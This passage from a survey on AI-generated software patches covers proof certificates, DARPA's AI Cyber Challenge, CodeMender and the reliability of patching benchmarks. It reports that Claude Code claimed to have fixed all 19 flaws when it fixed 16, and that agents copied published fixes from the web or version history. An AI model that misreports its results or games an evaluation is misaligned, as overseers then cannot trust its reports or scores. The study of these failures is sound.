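Relaxing a checker is risky because it may then accept wrong optimizations. The agent had to repair the checker's correctness proof each time, which rules out such errors. Each of the eight repairs took between 35 and 79 minutes and would have cost $7 to $44 at list prices, not counting failed attempts. The largest repair added 31 lines to the checker and 196 to its proof.

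The floating-point repair was less secure because the agent had to change an axiom about how the processor compares numbers, and no proof can show that the new axiom is right. The evidence for it comes from running the same instructions in the model and on a real processor.

Further random tests after the repairs found no more faults. Rinard also looked for repairs that made the tests pass without fixing the fault, and found none. But Axon compiles a small language, and Rinard was responsible for both the compiler and the repair system, so the success rate may not carry over to other software.

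### Records from older projects

A proof can also fail when the code has not changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes SPARK code for copying memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The current version of the prover searches differently and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. An AI agent repaired the proof in about an hour after a few hints, then adjusted it to work with a prover time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600.

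Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and this is a single case that he chose to publish. The case was also favorable because the code was already correct and its annotations explained most of the reasoning.

The seL4 microkernel is one of the best-known verified systems, and people wrote its original proofs by hand. Its developers at Trustworthy Systems estimate that the whole project, including design and implementation, took about 25 person-years. According to slides from the seL4 Foundation, updating the proofs for a new hardware platform takes an estimated few days to few weeks. That is a tiny fraction of the original effort, but each platform adds combinations that the developers have to keep checking. A port is a special kind of change, so the estimate doesn't reliably indicate how much proof work an ordinary patch needs.

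### Whether verified software is the easiest place to start

An AI system can reuse much of the earlier work when software already has proofs. Someone has already written and accepted the specification, which was the hardest part for the agent in SWE-Proof. Contracts keep a change from affecting most of the old proofs, and the ones that break are usually a good guide to writing their replacements. The xv6 updates took a median of 35 minutes, whereas the kernel's first proof took 102 days. Patch certificates are very probably easiest to produce for verified software when the change is a refactoring, an optimization, or a move to a new version of a compiler or prover.

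If code provably meets its specification, a bug that users notice must come from something the specification leaves out, from a false assumption, or from code without a proof. Axon's faults and those in and around lean-zip were all of these kinds. To certify a fix for such a bug, people have to extend the specification or correct an assumption, and an existing proof helps little with that. It does let them check that the fix has not broken anything proved before, which most projects cannot do after a patch.

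## What proof costs, and the weaker evidence used instead

Most software has no proofs to build on, and most AI-written patches come without a proof. These patches have other evidence, such as test results, a demonstration that the patch blocks an attack, or a second model's opinion. The midpoint bug shows what each kind of evidence can miss.

| Evidence | What it shows about a patched binary search | How a bad patch could still pass |
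| --- | --- | --- |
| The project's tests pass | The search works on the arrays in the tests | The old midpoint line passes too, because those arrays are short |
| A known exploit no longer works | One huge array no longer crashes the search | The patch rejects that array and leaves the midpoint line alone |
| Fuzzing finds no crash | The search survives many generated arrays | The fuzzer never generates an array with a billion elements |
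| Static analysis, which examines code without running it, reports nothing | The code contains no pattern that the tool recognizes as a fault | The search returns a wrong position without overflowing |
| The old and new versions agree on sample inputs | The patch preserves the results for those inputs | Both versions still contain the overflow |
| A second model approves the patch | The model noticed no serious fault | The model misread the code |

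### What deployed systems deliver

From 2023 to 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. In the final, the systems of seven teams worked alone for about 143 hours on C and Java projects, in which the organizers had planted most of the flaws. A system could submit four things for points, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*:

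- an input that triggers a flaw, which the rules call a proof of vulnerability
- a patch
- a verdict on whether a static analyzer's warning is right
- a bundle that links findings about the same flaw

None of these is a correctness proof. A "proof of vulnerability" proves only that the bug exists. A patch had to remove the flaw and keep the program working. In the semifinal, a team got credit for a patch only if it had its own input that triggered the bug. In the final, the organizers ran each patch against every team's triggering inputs, which was a stricter test because a patch may block one input and let another through.

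DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68% of those planted). Older accounts give lower rates because DARPA first counted 70 flaws. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The teams also supplied 11 patches for flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists three of these patches as having no triggering input, so there was not even evidence that they blocked an exploit.

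Four teams produced one-line patches, while Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reports that its system submitted the largest patch, at over 300 lines. The same kinds of test decided whether each patch earned points, although a 300-line patch has far more room for an unnoticed fault. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, explains that the finalists had to release their systems as open source, so outsiders can at least examine how the systems check their patches.

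In its first six months, Google DeepMind's CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, the largest of which had 4.5 million lines of code. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists the tools behind its patches, which include fuzzing, static analysis, comparison of the old and new versions, and SMT solvers. A language model also compares the two versions to check whether the patch broke anything. At that time, human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

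The SMT solvers help CodeMender analyze the code, but Popa and Flynn do not describe any proof that a maintainer could check afterwards. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) do not describe one either in *Now in preview*, which announced a version for Google's customers in July. That version builds an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, tests its fix, has a language model judge whether the program still works, and leaves approval to a developer. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* says the company publishes no formal evaluations for individual programming languages, so customers have to measure the tool's reliability themselves.

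CodeMender can also guard against a whole class of faults without a proof. Popa and Flynn describe how it annotated the image library libwebp so that the compiler inserts bounds checks. If the program tries to write past the end of a buffer, the check makes it crash. The fault may still be there, but an attacker can't use it to run code. The checks also add some work at run time, which Necula and Lee wanted to avoid with proof-carrying code.

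An agent's own report of success is weaker evidence than any of this. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code to repair 19 Java flaws from DARPA's competition. It repaired 16, more than any of the specialized systems in the study, but reported repairing all 19. One failure involved a ZooKeeper function that counts the colons in a server address. Each pass of its loop searched from the beginning and found the same colon again, so the loop never ended. Claude Code changed the code but stopped before testing the change against every input known to trigger the flaw.

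### Stopping an exploit without fixing the fault

A patch can stop an exploit and still be wrong. PHP's function `range(a, b)` returns a list of values from a to b. PHP assigns each type a number, and the old code added the two arguments' type numbers to decide whether both were strings. For `range(9.9, [])`, the sum was at least as high as for two strings, so PHP tried to read a string where there was none and crashed.

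PHP's developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch would raise an error unless both arguments are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a legitimate call in which PHP should convert `'0'` to a number.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026) use this example in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* to explain why they added a further test. Developers who fix a bug often add a test of how the repaired code should behave, and for PHP this test included `range(9.9, '0')`. Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, each with a developer's test that the agents didn't see.

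| Model | Patch stops the exploit | Existing tests pass | Developer's test passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, 101 patches stopped the exploit, but 33 of those failed the developer's test. The existing tests caught almost none of these failures. The newer models improved on both measures, but the exploit results alone would make the task look nearly solved.

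Some of the 33 patches may be correct, because a developer's test may allow only one of several acceptable behaviors, as OpenAI found for some tests in SWE-bench Verified. Le and colleagues also ran each model only once, on bugs from projects that are probably better maintained than most. Still, the result is consistent with the audit of SWE-Proof, in which 31.5% of the passing patches behaved differently from the correct patch.

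Test conditions can change the score as much as the choice of model does. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ projects, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developer's test rose only from 28% to 36% (from 7 to 9 of 25 bugs). For the Go projects, showing the model the exploit's source code had a similar effect. The share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, and the share that passed the developer's test rose from 41.9% to 48.4%.

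Some scores were wrong. One agent copied the published fix from the web, and another found the answer in the project's version history. A third agent's correct patch was scored as a failure because the agent had also improved a test file that the evaluation then tried to edit. Such conflicts can affect about 32% of the cases in a full run.

Le and colleagues then examined 13 benchmarks and datasets that other researchers use. Three accept a patch if it stops a single exploit, and six leave the full version history where an agent could find the fix. The researchers identified nine such problems, and each of the five benchmarks used with AI agents has at least one. A patching system's published success rate therefore means little without a description of the test used to measure it.

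### A structured argument that no program checks

Most patches will get some kind of review by a model, so it matters how reliable that is. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tried to improve it by making the model write out its argument. Given two patches for the same bug, the model has to predict whether they lead to the same test results. It can read the project but not run it, and it must fill in a template:

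1. State what each patch changes.
2. For each test, trace the code and predict whether the test passes with each patch.
3. If any prediction differs, name the test and the code responsible.
4. Conclude whether the patches are equivalent.

One pair of patches was meant to fix how Django prints the last two digits of a year before 1000. The first patch calls `format(476, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, and the second takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100. Without the template, the model concluded that both give 76. With the template, it had to trace the call and found that the patched file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

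The table gives the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 on the various tasks.

| Task | Without the template | With the template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare two patches (170 difficult pairs) | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Compare an agent's patch with the correct one (200 patches) | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Answer questions about code (15 questions) | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| Locate all the faulty lines within five guesses (90 bugs) | 43.3% | 47.8% |

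On the difficult pairs, the template needed about 2.8 times as many steps. The benefit also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 84.5% to 91.5% on the agents' patches but barely improved on the questions and got slightly worse at locating faults.

No program checks what the model writes in the template, so it is not a certificate in the sense that a patch certificate is, although Ugare and Chandra say it acts as one. Lean would reject a proof at the first invalid step, but a model can fill in every field of the template and still be wrong. On one question, Opus 4.5 carefully traced five functions, missed the later code that dealt with the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer. In about half of its 19 errors on the difficult pairs, it had overlooked a difference between the patches.

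A bigger obstacle to using the 93% as a guide to new patches is that the model in that experiment had the correct patch to compare with and could read the tests. Someone who receives a fix for a new bug has no correct patch. Ugare and Chandra mainly propose the method for training, where it could replace slow test runs on bugs with known fixes. For an ordinary review, the completed template is still useful because a person can check its claims one by one.

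### Choosing the cheapest sufficient evidence

A project may already have test results, type checks and a few proofs on file when an agent starts a new patch. Some will matter for the patch and others won't. Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, treats the choice between them as an optimization problem. The inputs are:

- R, the set of properties that must hold after the change
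- the available pieces of evidence, each with a cost and a list of the properties it establishes
- rules for combining properties, such as "if a and b hold, then c holds"

Let Cn(S) be everything that follows from a selection S of the evidence by applying the rules until nothing new appears. The task is to find the cheapest S from which every required property follows (R ⊆ Cn(S)). Goswami calls this selection an assurance envelope. A solver finds it, and a separate program reapplies the rules to confirm that it is sufficient.

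One example uses two small Rust programs, B and C, that AI agents had written earlier. Each program has records of a successful build, a local test covering all 30 combinations of state and event, and a trace test that ran 781 sequences of up to four events. Program C passed the trace test, but program B failed. The example assigns each piece of evidence a cost of 1.

| Change | Program C | Program B |
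| --- | --- | --- |
| Affects only single steps | Build and local test, cost 2 | Build and local test, cost 2 |
| Also affects what can happen later | Build, local test and trace test, cost 3 | No selection is sufficient |

The last result is the most useful because the agent then knows it needs new evidence before it can make that change. Dropping the rules that require two properties together would be dangerous. When Goswami dropped them in a test on 267 artificial tasks, 135 of the resulting selections were insufficient.

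When the method is applied to patches, people have to list the required properties and the rules by hand, which is the hardest part. The method also selects only from evidence that already exists, and its costs are not measured in money or time. A project could assign a cost to a proof that nobody has produced yet and use the solver to decide whether to produce it, but it would need a reasonable estimate of that cost.

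### What a patch certificate costs

The price has five parts, and different people pay them at different times. The figures come from experiments described earlier.

| Part | Who pays, and when | Published figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The project, whenever the required behavior changes | No separate figure for the verified key-value stores, whose specifications people wrote beforehand |
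| Proof search | The producer, for each patch | About 11 cents for one small Dafny function. $52 to $155 and 2 to 11 hours for each key-value store, including the code. |
| Checking | Every receiver | 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds for a packet filter in 1996 |
| Maintenance | The project, after later changes | A median of 35 minutes and two prompts for an update of xv6, $7 to $44 for a repair to the Axon compiler |
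| Human review | The project, for the specification and the assumptions | No record of the hours spent supervising the CertiRocq proof |

Model fees are the best documented part of a proof's cost, and they are low. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, two hours of an engineer's time cost more than the model fees for the most expensive key-value store. The total cost therefore depends mostly on specification and review, and the figures for those are poor. For example, the saving that Philipp reported for SPARK comes from a single module.

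If an AI system writes the specification, people still have to review it. In SWE-Proof, 44% of the specifications that the agent wrote for itself failed an audit. The certificates that take the least work are those that need no new specification, such as a proof that the patch causes no run-time errors. If someone has already described the reported fault, a proof that the patch changes nothing outside that fault also needs no new specification.

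Proof search can also take unexpectedly long. R2C2, for example, needed many hours for parts of a small image library. Most published prices, including Rinard's $7 to $44, cover only successful proofs, but a project also pays for failed attempts.

### Whether patching is still enough

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal verification company Galois, argues that the risk of not proving software correct has changed. It starts with Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use the same abilities, and they need only one good bug while defenders have to find them all, so a race to find bugs favors the attackers. A proof would rule out whole classes of bugs in a component before release.

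The best reply is that defenders can search for bugs first. They have the source code and can run the same models as attackers before every release, and an attacker can't exploit a bug that defenders have already fixed. If a program has a limited number of serious bugs, each round of fixes leaves fewer. Proofs also guarantee nothing about what they don't cover, which is where the bugs in lean-zip were. Galois' claim that a proof becomes "the last patch you need" is therefore too strong.

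But nobody can tell when all the bugs have been found, and the fixes may be faulty too, as Le and colleagues' results suggest. A proof has the advantage of showing that a given kind of fault is absent from the code it covers. Galois itself proposes to begin with critical components such as memory isolation, access control and cryptography. The argument for proof is convincing for those components, but it is much weaker as an argument against patching, because Firefox's users need the 423 fixes long before anyone could prove the browser correct.

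### Which software is suitable

A more cautious view is that proof suits cryptography, parsers and operating-system kernels, but not most applications. A cipher has a short mathematical definition that will be the same in ten years, and one mistake in its code can affect millions of users. A web shop has no such definition, its requirements change every few weeks, and most of its bugs are merely annoying. So far, nearly all the large AI-written proofs concern compilers, data stores or security software, which fits this view.

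SWE-Proof is the best evidence that formal specification can work for ordinary software, because its verified specifications all concern ordinary Python programs. A plotting library has no complete specification, but "the bounds contain every point" is easy to state. The particular property has to be stable and easy to state, and many applications have a few like that, such as who may read a record or how money moves between accounts.

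However, the specifications in SWE-Proof covered only part of each change and helped the agent only on smaller patches. We can reasonably expect proofs about selected properties of ordinary applications, but not proofs that whole applications are correct.

### Assurance for the money

Others would spend the money on tests and fuzzing. Most projects already have tests, and a fuzzer can detect a crash without a specification. Fuzzing also runs the real program, so it can expose faults in the compiler, the runtime and the libraries, as it did with lean-zip. The teams in the final of DARPA's competition spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models.

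DARPA puts the cost at about $152 for each successful task, which could be a patch, a triggering input, a verdict or a bundle. This figure therefore isn't comparable to the $155 for a verified key-value store. Dividing the entire $359,000 by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw, but that isn't the price of a patch either, because several teams may have patched the same flaw and much of the money went into searching for flaws.

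A project's first hundred tests find many bugs with little effort, but later ones find fewer, whereas a proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones. A project with no tests should therefore write some before attempting proofs, but one that has fuzzed a parser for years may get more from a proof than from further testing.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same patches and budget, including wages, and count the remaining faults. The figures from DARPA and from the proof experiments measure different work, so they can't provide this comparison.

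### What companies and public programs have demonstrated

In its essay, Galois announces benchmarks for AI-written proofs, better tools, and verified versions of critical systems. The AI successes it cites are in mathematics, including solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, but EasyProver's results showed that skill in mathematics carries over only partly to software.

Other companies have published more specific results, although most are small. Logical Intelligence published Aleph's two short theorems about Plonky3, and AdaCore published one repaired SPARK proof. Amazon's use of SampCert is the clearest commercial case because a paid service depends on the verified code. It shows that a company can rely on verified code in production, but it doesn't show how much certifying a stream of patches would cost.

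DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate their systems into critical infrastructure software. DARPA's competition showed that AI systems can patch planted flaws in large projects within about an hour. It did not test whether they can also produce proofs, because the rules gave no points for them.
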